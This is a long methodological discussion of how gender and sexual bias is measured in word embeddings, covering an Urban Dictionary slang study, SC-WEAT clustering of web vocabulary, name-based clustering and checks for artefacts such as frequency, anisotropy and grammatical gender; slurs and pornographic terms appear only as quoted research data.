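The filter was strict. Nguyen, McGillivray and Yasseri (2017) collected the complete dictionary a year earlier for *Emo, Love, and God* and found about 1.6 million headwords, so the slang study kept roughly 8% of them. Votes are a doubtful sign of quality, though. Definitions with many upvotes also tended to have many downvotes, which suggests that votes mostly reflect how many people saw an entry. Nguyen and colleagues also had crowd workers rank definitions of the same word by offensiveness. The workers ranked the top-voted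 definitions as slightly less offensive than randomly chosen ones, so there is no sign that the filter made the corpus unusually offensive.

Kulkarni and Wang trained the slang vectors on the example sentences. They obtained a list of about 5,000 slang words that are also names, among them "ria", "annabelle" and "sangeeta" for women and "vance" and "reuben" for men. They used software to guess the gender of each name, then scored all the names in the slang embedding and, for comparison, in the widely used Google News embedding.

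Female names had a higher mean score than male names in both embeddings, and names of both sexes scored higher in slang than in news. Kulkarni and Wang call these differences statistically significant, but they don't name the test or give a p-value, the spread of the scores, or the number of names of each sex. They show the four means only in a bar chart, without printing the numbers. The direction of the gap is clear, but readers can't calculate its effect size, and with about 5,000 names even a small gap could be statistically significant.

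The higher scores in slang are harder to interpret than the gap between the sexes, because the two embeddings differ in more than their subject matter. Cosines may be higher in the slang embedding whatever the words, as another of Kulkarni and Wang's results suggests. They measured the similarity of religious words, such as "muslim" and "atheist", to a list that included "terrorist" and "evil" but also "good" and "suave". The average over all pairs was 0.34 in slang and 0.16 in Google News. They read this as stronger religious prejudice in slang, but prejudice should not raise similarity to abuse and praise alike. Comparing women's names with men's avoids this problem, since both groups come from the same embedding.

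### How the software guessed gender

Kulkarni and Wang assigned genders to names using SexMachine, a small program that looks names up in a list, although they call it a pre-trained model. Its page on PyPI, an archive of Python software, lists five possible answers: male, female, mostly male, mostly female and androgynous. Names missing from the list are classed as androgynous. The answer can depend on the country. For example, "Jamie" is mostly female by default but mostly male in Great Britain. Kulkarni and Wang mention only male and female names in their slang study and do not explain what happened to the rest.

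The name list is fairly accurate for the names it covers. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* (Santamaría and Mihaljević, 2018) tested another program that uses the same data, about 45,000 names, on 5,779 researchers whose gender was known. The program assigned no gender to 20% of them, and 2.6% of the male and female labels it did assign were wrong. It did worst on East Asian names. Newer services assign a gender to almost everyone but make more mistakes. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* compared services on 11,999 people, and three of the newer ones had error rates between about 5% and 9%.

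Names placed in the wrong group probably did not create the gap, because random errors make men and women look more alike. If 2.6% of the names in each group belong in the other, a true gap of 0.060 would be measured as about 0.057. Missing names are more of a concern because they limit the result to the cultures that the list covers well.

Capitalization could also cause errors. SexMachine distinguishes "Sally" from "sally" by default, and some embeddings do too. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) treats "John" and "john" as separate entries and removes "john" because it is rarer. The slang study prints its names in lower case but does not specify which form it looked up in Google News, which has separate vectors for the two. If it used lower case, the news scores would be based only on the unusual cases where a name appears without its capital.

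### Occupations in the same embedding

Urban Dictionary's users are mostly young, so their slang might show weaker traditional stereotypes. Kulkarni and Wang tested this with a list of occupations and direct bias, a score from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* That paper takes ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", subtracts one vector from the other in each pair, and finds the direction g that best accounts for the differences. Direct bias is the average of |cos(w, g)| over words w that should be neutral. Because it uses absolute values, strongly male and strongly female jobs both raise the score instead of cancelling out.

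The result was 0.09 for slang, compared with 0.08 for 327 occupations in Google News. Kulkarni and Wang conclude that slang contains traditional stereotypes at a level comparable to the news. The words at the male end of the scale were "gangster", "officer", "warrior", "commander" and "soldier", and those at the female end were "stylist", "sailor", "socialite", "counselor" and "missionary". Most of the male words fit a familiar stereotype, but "sailor" doesn't fit a female one.

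The two numbers are less alike than they look, because the slang vectors have 100 dimensions and the Google News vectors have 300. Mirzaev and colleagues trained embeddings of different sizes on the same Wikipedia articles and found that direct bias falls steeply as the number of dimensions increases. They attribute this to cosine similarity itself, since arbitrary pairs of words also become less similar with more dimensions.

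For random directions in d dimensions, the average of |cos| is about √(2 / (πd)), which is 0.080 for 100 dimensions and 0.046 for 300. By this measure, the slang score of 0.09 (100 dimensions) is only just above chance, while the Google News score of 0.08 (300 dimensions) is well above it. These baselines are not exact, because real word vectors do not spread out evenly in all directions. Still, the occupational bias may be considerably weaker in slang than in news, even though the slang score is slightly higher.

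Direct bias also has a weakness in how it finds g. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) constructs a case in which a word equally similar to both groups gets the highest possible score and a fully biased word gets zero. This happens when the pairs differ from one another more strongly in some other respect than they do in gender. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) got better results by averaging the differences between the pairs. The sexual prejudice score avoids this problem because it relies on labelled names instead of estimating a gender direction.

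### Names that were already slang

The most important limitation of the name experiment is its sample. Kulkarni and Wang did not take the names of 5,000 ordinary people. They took names that someone had considered worth an entry in a slang dictionary. An entry for a name is often a joke, a compliment or an act of revenge. Nguyen and colleagues had crowd workers label a sample of entries, and about 35% of those for proper nouns expressed only an opinion, compared with under 10% of the others. (Proper nouns include places and bands as well as people.)

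Such a sample could exaggerate the gap. If people write entries for men's names for many reasons, but for women's names mostly to comment on a woman's looks or sex life, the female names in the dictionary would be more sexual than female names in general. The same test on names from birth records would then give a smaller gap. The sample could also understate the gap if it includes men's names such as "Dick" and "Randy", which are sexual words in their own right and would raise the male average.

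The sentences are also unusual because people wrote them to illustrate a definition, and they use the name as a common noun. In the example for "ria", someone calls a girl "such a ria". A vector learned from this reflects what contributors think a "ria" is like rather than how people talk about women called Ria. The name may also occur in the examples for other words, where its use would be more normal. But with at most ten definitions per word, a rare name's vector may come mostly from a handful of sentences by a few contributors.

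Urban Dictionary's contributors are not a cross-section of English speakers. Ging, Lynn and Rosati (2020), in *Neologising misogyny*, used machine learning to study the dictionary's entries from 1999 to 2016, and read a smaller set of trending ones themselves. Their main figures appear in *Urban Dictionary's growing lexicon of misogyny*. The program classified 9.53% of the whole dictionary as misogynistic. Among 776 definitions of trending words related to sex or gender, the researchers judged 30.4% to be misogynistic. In the same set, 38.1% openly addressed the reader as a man, and only one definition addressed the reader as a woman. Many of the sexual terms were inventions that hardly anyone uses, which agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that crowd workers did not know most of the meanings in their sample.

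An embedding trained on such sentences is therefore decent evidence of what Urban Dictionary's contributors write, but poor evidence of how young people speak. The experiment shows that, across thousands of names, women's names appeared in the contributors' example sentences in contexts more like those of the eleven list words than men's names did. As in the three-word example, a few insults for women could account for the whole gap.

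The Google News test still uses the names with slang entries, but journalists did not write their articles to explain what "a debby" is, so the odd example sentences cannot explain the gap there. News coverage of sexual assaults, mentioned earlier, might be enough to explain it.

One could estimate the gap better by repeating the experiment with names from birth records and reporting the gap for each word on the list. Kulkarni and Wang suggest studying slang in forums and micro-blogs, where people use names to talk about someone rather than to define a word.

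## Scoring the whole vocabulary against male and female words

A researcher who starts from a list of sexual words, as Kulkarni and Wang did, learns only about the words on that list. The reverse procedure starts from a few plainly male and female words, scores every other word in the embedding against them, and collects the words that lean strongly towards one sex. If many of the words on the female side turn out to be sexual, the researcher's choice of sexual words can't explain it, because the procedure didn't start from any. The result still depends on the choice of male and female words and on how the researcher sorts the collected words.

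### The single-category association test

The usual score for this is the single-category association test (SC-WEAT). Caliskan and colleagues used it in 2022 with eight words for each sex:

- **Female:** female, she, her, hers, woman, girl, daughter, sister
- **Male:** male, he, him, his, man, boy, son, brother

For a word w, the effect size is

ES(w) = (mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)) / s,

where a runs over the female words, b runs over the male words, and s is the standard deviation of all the cosines together (sixteen of them here). A positive score means that w is closer to the female words. By convention, 0.20 counts as small, 0.50 as medium and 0.80 as large.

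Suppose a word has invented cosines of 0.40, 0.36 and 0.38 with three female words, and 0.30, 0.28 and 0.32 with three male words. The averages are 0.38 and 0.30, so the difference is 0.08. The six cosines have a sample standard deviation, which divides by five instead of six, of about 0.047. Dividing 0.08 by the unrounded standard deviation gives an effect size of about 1.69.

The p-value usually comes from dividing the same cosines into two groups in every possible way and counting how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. Six cosines can form two groups of three in 20 ways, and the real division gives the largest difference, so p is 1/20, or 0.05. With eight words for each sex, there are 12,870 ways, which allows much smaller p-values.

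SC-WEAT is the one-word version of the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which imitates a psychological test that times how quickly people sort words. WEAT compares two sets of words, for instance sexual words X and food words Y. If g(w) is the top half of the formula above, the WEAT effect size is

d = (mean of g over X − mean of g over Y) / (standard deviation of g over both sets).

This score is harder to interpret. A positive d could mean that sexual words are close to female words, or only that food words are close to male ones. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* (Bailey, Williams and Cimpian, 2022) gives an example of this ambiguity, using 178 personality traits that people consider typical of one sex. Words for women were closer to the traits considered feminine than to the masculine ones, while words for men were about equally close to both. A WEAT on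 the same data shows a gender stereotype but not that it concerns women only. For sexual words, it is therefore safer to report the average cosine with female words and with male words separately.

### A large effect from a small difference

The effect size says nothing about how big the difference is in cosine terms. To see this, move every cosine in the example ten times closer to their overall average of 0.34:

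| | Female words | Male words | Difference | Standard deviation | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40, 0.36, 0.38 | 0.30, 0.28, 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.047 | 1.69 |
| Shrunk | 0.346, 0.342, 0.344 | 0.336, 0.334, 0.338 | 0.008 | 0.0047 | 1.69 |

The difference and the standard deviation shrink together, so their ratio stays the same. In the second row, the word is almost equally close to the male and female words, but the effect size still counts as very large because every female word is slightly closer to it than every male word.

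Tiny differences can also produce sizeable effect sizes in real data. Bailey and colleagues found that general words for people, such as "someone" and "humanity", were closer to words for men than to words for women by an average of 0.017, with a nearly medium effect size of 0.47. For a list of 538 personality traits, a difference of 0.013 gave an effect size of 0.29. They report both numbers, so readers can see that the associations are consistent but slight.

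The SC-WEAT effect size also has a maximum just below 2, because the gap between the two groups adds to the standard deviation in the denominator. Cohen's d, the standard measure it resembles, divides by the spread within the groups. That spread is 0.02 in the example, so Cohen's d would be 4. The two measures nearly agree for small and medium effects, but an SC-WEAT score of 1.69 is close to the maximum and does not show that an effect is twice the size of a "large" one. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and co-workers that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

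### The 2022 study of web text

Caliskan and colleagues applied SC-WEAT to a GloVe embedding with vectors of 300 numbers for 2.2 million words. The embedding came from 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, as it stood in 2014. Capitalized and lower-case forms had separate vectors. The study then went as follows:

1. It scored words against the eight female and eight male words.
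2. For each sex, it took the 1,000 most frequent words that had an effect size of at least 0.50 in that direction and a p-value below 0.05.
3. It sorted each set of 1,000 into eleven clusters with a method called k-means. The program starts with eleven points, assigns each word to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its words, and repeats this until the groups settle.
4. The researchers read the clusters and gave each one a name.

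The researchers chose eleven clusters because more would have made the groups only slightly tighter. The 1,000 words for each sex are the most common ones past a threshold, so they are not necessarily the ones most strongly associated with that sex. The p-value was probably the stricter condition, because with eight male and eight female words to score against, a one-sided permutation test gives p below 0.05 only for effect sizes above about 0.8.

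Two of the eleven female clusters were sexual, while none of the male clusters were. The researchers called the two "obscene adult material" and "sexual profanities". The other nine female clusters covered subjects such as beauty, cooking, health and women's names.

The study's appendix lists every word, including the 67 and 40 in the two sexual clusters, which together make up about 11% of the female total. Only about five are insults, such as "slut" and "whore". Most of the rest name bodies, underwear and sexual acts, or are stock terms from pornographic websites, such as "galleries", "pics" and "xxx". The two clusters are also nearly the same group of words, one in lower case and the other capitalized. Of the 40 capitalized words, 26 appear in lower case in the other cluster. The count of two sexual clusters out of eleven therefore partly reflects how this embedding treats capital letters.

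These clusters include several everyday words, such as "teen", "movies", "webcam", "Mom", "Wife" and "Asian". They also include "girl", which is a problem for the method because "girl" is one of the eight female words. If "girl" appears on many pornographic pages, other words from those pages will be close to it. They could then score as female without being any closer to "she" or "sister" than to "he" or "brother". Repeating the analysis without "girl" and "boy" would show how much this matters. Bailey and colleagues checked their own lists this way, leaving out one word at a time, and their results stayed similar.

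The lack of a sexual cluster for men is weaker evidence than it looks. Neither the male nor the female list contains "gay", "penis", or the lower-case words "sex" and "porn", although "Sex" and "Porn" are on the female list. Presumably these common words were not associated strongly enough with either sex. The procedure keeps only words clearly associated with one sex, so it discards any sexual vocabulary that people use about both men and women.

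Among the 10,000 most frequent words, 2,686 had a male effect size above 0.50 and only 1,229 had a female one. The list of 1,000 female words therefore probably includes rarer words than the male list, and word frequency can itself affect the score.

### Male desire or pornographic websites

Caliskan and colleagues argue that the everyday words in the sexual clusters have taken on sexual meanings from their contexts, and that male desires and preferences are creating "the identity of girls and women". They interpret the presence of "Asian" in these clusters as a bias against Asian women in particular.

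A simpler explanation is that the web contains a lot of pornography and advertising for it, as ConceptNet's developers pointed out in 2017. Pornographic sites sort their videos with a small set of labels, and most of the everyday words in the clusters are those labels. *Flattening Fantasies* (Chandio, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) studied the titles of 5.4 million videos on the pornographic site xHamster. It describes "teen" and "Asian" as recurring categories of the genre. "Amateur" is another, and one title quoted in the paper contains "amateur", "Asian" and "Wife". The researchers collected the titles in 2024, ten years after the crawl behind GloVe, so the titles are evidence about the genre rather than about GloVe's sources.

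The word lists in the 2022 study suggest that at least one word's sexual association comes from the titles of pornographic videos. "Mom" and "Moms" are in a sexual cluster, but "mom", "moms" and "mother" are in the cluster for health and relationships, with "nurse" and "pregnancy". If English speakers generally sexualized mothers, the lower-case forms should show it too. The study notes that capitalized forms are more common in titles and headings, and pornographic sites have millions of video titles. The same comparison is less helpful for "teen", which is in a sexual cluster in both forms, and impossible for "Asian", which is always capitalized. However, "Asian" could have been placed in the cluster of words from web article titles, as "Czech" and "Bollywood" were.

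The two explanations are partly compatible. Chandio and colleagues themselves discuss pornography in terms of a "male gaze" that reduces women to objects of men's pleasure, so male desire may well explain why the sites use these labels. It is still disputed whether the clusters reveal anything about how people write outside pornography.

The most direct test would be to remove pornographic pages and advertisements from the crawl, retrain the embedding and repeat the clustering. If "teen" and "Asian" moved to other clusters, pornography would explain their original placement. If women still had a sexual cluster and men did not, the pattern would extend beyond pornography. Researchers could also count how many uses of "teen" come from pornographic sites. Caliskan and colleagues could not do either because they had only the finished embedding, without its training text.

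Another test is to run the same procedure on text that contains little pornography. The source can matter a good deal, as Napp (2023) found in *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*. She measured stereotypes about careers, mathematics and science in embeddings for dozens of languages, once with Wikipedia and once with Common Crawl. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.59. (A correlation of 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly.)

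Some evidence from other text points to a wider pattern. Kulkarni and Wang found women's names closer than men's to their list of sexual and abusive words in Google News, which is not a pornographic source. *Reflecting the Male Gaze* (2024) used WEAT on novels from the 19th and 20th centuries and found that they associated physical appearance with women more than with men. But the second result is about appearance rather than sex, and neither study tested whether words like "teen" and "Mom" had taken on a sexual meaning. The 2022 clusters are therefore good evidence that pornography shaped this embedding but weak evidence about English in general.

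The cause makes little difference to someone who builds software with the embedding. Either way, a search engine that uses the embedding may treat a harmless query about teenagers or Asian women as a query for pornography. Caliskan and colleagues raise a similar concern about systems that link text to images.

### Starting from names instead of "she" and "he"

Eight female words treat women as a single group, although writers may sexualize some women more than others. Swinger, De-Arteaga and their co-authors avoided this in *What are the biases in my word embedding?* by letting the groups emerge from first names. Their program works in five steps:

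1. It takes first names from US birth records and removes those with another common use, such as "May" and "Virginia".
2. It sorts the names into 12 groups by their vectors, using k-means. It receives no information about the sex or ethnicity of the people who have the names.
3. It sorts the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 categories, which turn out to cover topics such as food, jobs and sports.
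4. Within each category, it assigns every word to the closest group of names, and picks the three words that stand out most for each group.
5. It checks whether chance could explain each association. To do this, it rotates all the names together in a random direction relative to the words, repeats the search, and counts how often the result is as strong as the real one. It does so 10,000 times.

The program tests hundreds of associations, so some would pass an ordinary significance test by chance. The last step corrects for this by keeping the expected share of false discoveries at or below 5%.

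The groups reflected sex, age and ethnicity closely. In the Google News embedding, one group was 98% female and another only 4% female. Comparing words within a category can also show differences between groups of women that scoring each word alone would probably hide. Among job titles in Google News, the words for a mostly female group were "supermodel", "beauty queen" and "stripper", while those for an older female group were "registered nurse", "homemaker" and "chairwoman". SC-WEAT, which scores each word alone, would probably score all six as female.

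The categories also help with ambiguous words. One mostly female group had "hooker" as a typical word. It most likely refers to the rugby position, not a sexual insult, because it appeared in the sports category next to "footy".

The researchers ran the program on three embeddings. It found 235 significant associations in the one trained on news, and 160 in fastText and 442 in GloVe, which were both trained on web text. They then asked crowd workers which group of names society would stereotypically connect with each set of words, and how offensive the associations were. The workers' most common choice matched the program's for 72% of the leading associations from news, 80% from fastText and 48% from GloVe.

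Some of the associations the workers found most offensive were sexual, and these came from the web embeddings. In GloVe, "pornstar", "hottie" and "nubile" were associated with a group of names that was 89% female, with an average birth year of 1987. In fastText, "busty" and "maid" were associated with a group that was 93% female and 64% Hispanic. The news embedding's most offensive associations concerned crime, immigration and ethnicity. This fits the view that pornography on the web contributes to the strongest sexual associations, although news text also contains some, such as the one for "stripper". These results also suggest that sexual associations are stronger for some groups of women than for others, which a test using a single list of female words cannot detect.

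An early draft of *What are the biases in my word embedding?* showed names directly above the offensive words. This took some colleagues aback, and it could be especially hurtful for readers who found their own name there. The researchers moved the names to a separate table and labelled the columns of words with codes. They also masked slurs with asterisks and used only names shared by at least 1,000 people, so that no name would point to one person. They considered leaving out the words altogether, but decided that this would obscure the problem they wanted to expose. The 2022 study instead printed all the words in full after a content warning.

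### What newer embeddings show

Newer embeddings still contain gender associations. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used WEAT on two of them, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding, to compare job postings that stress assertive qualities with postings that stress caring ones. The assertive postings were closer to male words and the caring ones to female words, with effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45. These associations are strong, since the maximum is about 2, but the effect sizes do not measure how large the differences in cosine were.

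Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, scored about 103,000 English words and phrases in 12 models, from static embeddings to recent language models. They found that abstract terms lean male and concrete terms lean female. On a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), the most female tenth of the terms averaged 3.42 and the most male tenth 2.83.

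Sexual words might score as slightly female just because many of them name concrete things, such as body parts and clothes. The effect is probably minor. The average correlation for single words was only -0.085, so concreteness accounts for less than 1% of the variation in their scores. A study could still compare "breasts" and "lingerie" with equally concrete words that have nothing to do with sex, such as "elbows" and "curtains".

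Taking word vectors from a language model creates a more serious problem, because in some models nearly all the vectors point in almost the same direction. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, measured the average cosine between two randomly chosen vectors in seven models. It was 0.06 in the static Google News embedding, 0.19 in a GloVe embedding and 0.997 in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In GPT-2, then, the vector for almost any word points in nearly the same direction as the vectors for both "she" and "he". The effect size does not show this, because dividing by the standard deviation makes even tiny differences look normal in size.

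To correct this, they subtract the average vector from every vector and then rescale the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions. In GPT-2, this raised the correlation between cosine similarity and people's judgements of how related two words are from 0.26 to 0.62. Ono and colleagues also ran ten standard bias tests (WEATs) on each of the seven models. With the correction, 12 of the 70 results lost statistical significance and 10 gained it.

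The correction reversed some associations. Before it, GPT-2 linked mathematics more closely to women and the arts to men, with an effect size of -0.58. Afterwards, the effect size was 0.69 in the stereotypical direction. The correction also changed some results for static embeddings. In the Google News embedding, the links between men and mathematics and between men and science were significant only before the correction, while the link between men's names and careers hardly changed.

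None of these 2026 studies reports a result for sexual words, so they do not show whether the sexual clusters from the 2022 study would appear in a current model. Repeating that study would require checking how similar the vectors of random words are in the new model and correcting the vectors if necessary. Merging capitalized and lower-case forms would also be worthwhile, so that one sexual topic could not count as two clusters.

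## Checking that a difference is not an artefact

Women's names can score higher than men's on a sexual word list for reasons unrelated to sex. For example, the women's names may be closer to words of every kind, or they may be rarer. It makes sense to start with the checks that need only the finished embedding and a few extra word lists, because the others need word counts, or the original text and time to retrain on it.

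### Neutral words as a baseline

In the invented example from earlier, a female name averaged 0.34 on a sexual word list and a male name 0.28. The first check is to score the same names against neutral words, such as "puzzle", "north" and "vitamins":

| | Female name | Male name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual words | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Neutral words | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Sexual minus neutral | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

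Here the female name is 0.06 closer to everything, including the neutral words, so the gap disappears. If both names had averaged 0.20 on the neutral words, the whole gap would have remained, even though the first row would have been the same.

Such a difference can arise because the vectors in an embedding often share a direction, and a name more closely aligned with it has a higher cosine with almost every word. Ono and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average vector from every vector.

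A score without a baseline can be misleading. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* re-examines a test in which an average cosine of about 0.14 between religious words and stereotypes counted as a sign of bias in a Reddit embedding. By that standard, 44% of the words on a neutral list, including "hamburger" and "attic", were also too close to the religious words or too far from them.

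Someone has to read the neutral list before using it. This one also contains "rectum" and "ponce", which is British slang for a pimp or an effeminate man. Both words would distort the baseline in a test about sexual terms, though they do little harm in a test about religion.

A second control list should contain ordinary words about people, such as "tired" or "neighbour", because names are likely to be closer to these than to words like "attic". In GloVe, the Bayesian study found that words like "she" and "uncle" were much closer to gender stereotypes than to neutral words, but no closer to the stereotypes than to ordinary human attributes. "Slut" and "whore" also describe people, so a name may be close to them partly for that reason.

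### Comparing two embeddings

A baseline is even more necessary when the scores come from different embeddings. In Kulkarni and Wang's slang study, for example, the cosine similarity between religious words and a list of prejudice words was 0.18 higher in the slang embedding than in the Google News embedding. This may partly be because cosines are generally higher in the slang embedding, which they trained on far less text. The low p-value (p < 0.0001) doesn't rule this out, because a general rise in cosines would also produce a low p-value.

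This explanation is an inference, because Kulkarni and Wang report no scores for neutral words, but it is plausible. *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words* (2015) found that randomly chosen pairs of words were somewhat similar on average in an embedding of specialised physics texts with a vocabulary of only about 44,000 terms.

One could test the inference by scoring the religious words and the names, which also scored higher in slang, against neutral words in both embeddings. If the religious words were also about 0.18 closer to neutral words in slang, their higher score would not be evidence of extra prejudice. A stricter test would be to train a new embedding on a news sample as small as the Urban Dictionary examples, with the same settings, so that only the kind of text differed.

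An embedding's settings can change a result even when the text stays the same. Chaloner and Maldonado (2019), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains*, tested two sets of word embeddings trained on the same biomedical papers. With a window of two words, the link of men with strength and women with weakness had an effect size of 0.48 and was not significant (p = 0.10). With a window of 30 words, the effect size was 0.72 and significant (p = 0.02).

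They also tested a small Wikipedia embedding with a vocabulary of 7,400 words. It showed the reverse of the usual link of men with intelligence and women with appearance, scoring -0.64 compared with 0.98 for Google News. But the small embedding lacked 21 of the 25 intelligence words and 18 of the 25 appearance words, so the two tests hardly measured the same thing. Sexual slang is especially likely to be missing from a small collection of formal text. A comparison should therefore use only words that both embeddings contain.

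### Trying other word lists

A result may also depend on which words the researcher chose. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers on bias. They measured how close six published lists of female words were to unpleasant words in book reviews, as a scholar might do to find out whether reviewers portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. The lists gave similar results in reviews of romances but widely varying results in reviews of history and biography, so a conclusion about the two genres would depend on the list. One of the six lists contains jobs such as "nanny" and "librarians" and represents women in general poorly, but the example shows how easily a borrowed list can mislead a researcher.

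Antoniak and Mimno also measured how well a method separates two lists of words. They ranked the whole vocabulary along the scale and compared the average ranks of the lists. A score of 0 means the averages are the same, and 1 means the lists are as far apart as possible. In Wikipedia text, a list of words for female relatives ("sister", "aunt") scored 0.91 against a list for male relatives. A list that includes "countrywoman", "sororal" and "witches" scored only 0.38 against its male counterpart, although its words are just as female by definition.

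The sexual words need a similar check, to see whether they behave as a group. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, use Cronbach's alpha for this, a standard measure from psychology:

α = t / (t − 1) × (1 − sum of the words' variances / variance of their total),

where t is the number of words. For a sexual word list, one could calculate the variances across names. Suppose three words each have a variance of 0.01. If names that are close to one word tend to be close to the others, with covariances of 0.005, the total has a variance of 0.06 and alpha is 0.75. If the words vary independently, the total has a variance of 0.03 and alpha is 0. The usual minimum is 0.7, and a list that mixes insults to women with insults to gay men might well fall short of it.

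Most of the word lists that Du and colleagues tested reached 0.7, but scores varied with the text. Their list of maths words, for example, was consistent in a Reddit forum about science but inconsistent in one about history. A sexual word list that works on web pages therefore needs checking again before use on news.

A tester can repeat the comparison with several published lists of male and female words, then rerun it leaving out one sexual word at a time, and report the range of results.

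### Word frequency

Frequent words tend to score as male in GloVe and rarer words as female. To test whether this reflects how people write, *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* shuffled all the words of the English Wikipedia five separate times and trained embeddings on the results. Every word kept its frequency but lost its context, so a sound measure should have found no gender associations.

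In both skip-gram and GloVe, words with more than about 10,000 occurrences scored as male, with large effect sizes, and in GloVe rare words again scored as female. The researchers suspect this is because the gendered words themselves differ in frequency. In Wikipedia, "he" occurs 11.8 million times, "she" 3.5 million times and "hers" only 5,706 times. All three are among the same sixteen words that Caliskan and colleagues used for their clusters of web vocabulary.

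Names have the same problem. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022) used WEAT on social media text. The scores mostly measured how rare Black names were, though they seemed to show where hostility to Black Americans was strongest. Embeddings tend to place rare words near negative ones, and Black names are rarer where fewer Black people live. The study calls the apparent linguistic bias a "complete methodological artifact". If a newspaper mentions women less often than men, women's names could end up closer to rare sexual insults in the same way.

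The simplest way to control for word frequency is to pair each female name with a male name that occurs about equally often, and each sexual word with an equally frequent neutral one. Anyone who has the training text can also shuffle it, retrain the model, and measure how much of the difference remains.

Another option is to avoid embeddings and count. The frequency study recommends a measure based on pointwise mutual information,

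log (P(x | female words) / P(x | male words)),

where P(x | female words) is the probability of finding the word x near a female word. If "sexy" makes up 30 of every million words near female words and 10 of every million near male words, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. In the shuffled text, this measure leaned slightly towards men but showed no clear dependence on frequency. It is noisy for rare words, however, and it misses links between words that share neighbours without appearing together.

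### Retraining the embedding

Skip-gram starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same text give different vectors. Du and colleagues trained 32 embeddings for each combination of three texts and two methods, changing only the random start. They rated the consistency of each word's gender score, treating values below 0.5 as poor and above 0.75 as good. Most words scored above 0.6. For skip-gram on Wikipedia, only one of 10,000 common words (0.01%) was poor. The share was ten times as high in the full vocabulary, which includes many rare words.

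Random starts are therefore a minor worry for common words, but the choice of formula may matter more. Du and colleagues compared three ways of scoring gender bias. The scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 overall but often agreed poorly on individual words.

The result also depends on which sentences happen to be in the text. Antoniak and Mimno retrained on 20 random resamplings of each collection, each repeating some documents and leaving out others. In the Urban Dictionary study, resampling would show whether a rare name's score depends on one person's joke. Outsiders cannot do this with an embedding such as Google News because they have only the fixed result of a single run, which was subject to the same element of chance.

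### Significance tests over thousands of words

If a researcher tests 10,000 words and accepts every p-value below 0.05, about 500 will pass even if none has a real association. A common correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position i at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × i / m, and keeps every word up to that point. On average, no more than about 5% of the words kept should be false discoveries.

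The correction is hard to pass with short gendered word lists. With eight male and eight female words, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 12,870, or about 0.00008. In a test of 10,000 words, none can pass unless at least 16 have that p-value.

No correction helps if researchers pick words for their scores and then test the same scores. Chaloner and Maldonado did this when searching for new kinds of gender bias. They sorted the vocabulary of Google News into 3,000 clusters, took the most male and most female words from each, and ran a WEAT on them. The effect sizes they show are almost all 1.97, close to the maximum of 2. But among 1,000 random scores, roughly the average cluster size, the highest 20 and the lowest 20 also differ by an effect size of about 1.97. A fair test would choose the words using one embedding and score them in another, trained on different text.

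*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* also criticises the usual tests for averaging many cosines into one number per word and then treating these averages as the raw data, which hides how much the cosines vary. To demonstrate the danger, the researchers simulated WEATs on random, unbiased cosines and report that about 38% of the runs had an effect size of at least 1.27. That figure looks wrong, because standard theory gives less than 1% for the 16 independent words they describe.

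Their alternative is still useful. It keeps every cosine and estimates an average for each name or gendered word and for the whole group at once, with a range of plausible values for each average. The ranges were wide for the short word lists common in this research, and they usually gave no strong reason to claim a systematic bias. They would probably be similarly wide for a list of eleven sexual words.

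### Grammatical gender

Spanish and German nouns have a grammatical gender even when they name things. In Spanish, "sexo" (sex) is masculine and "pornografía" is feminine, and the articles and adjectives around them change to match. Words for women also take feminine articles and adjectives, so an embedding can place "pornografía" closer to those words for purely grammatical reasons.

The effect of grammatical gender can be larger than the stereotypes researchers are looking for. McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, trained embeddings on film and television subtitles. They chose objects whose nouns have opposite genders in Spanish and German, such as the sun, masculine in Spanish and feminine in German. In both languages, masculine nouns were closer to male words and feminine nouns to female words,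 with an effect size of 1.9. The link of men with careers and women with family had effect sizes of about 0.9 in German and 1.0 in Spanish, and neither was significant. In English, which lacks grammatical gender, the same link had a significant effect size of 1.6.

When McCurdy and Serbetçi reduced every word to its dictionary form before training, most of the effect of grammatical gender disappeared. Using equal numbers of masculine and feminine nouns deals with the effect without removing gender marking from the text. They used five of each for every topic. A test of sexual terms could do the same, with equally balanced neutral nouns as a baseline.

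### Bias that survives "debiasing"

Artefacts can also hide an association. Some researchers adjust embeddings to remove gender bias, usually by making neutral words equally close to "he" and "she". A test based on those two words will then find no difference.

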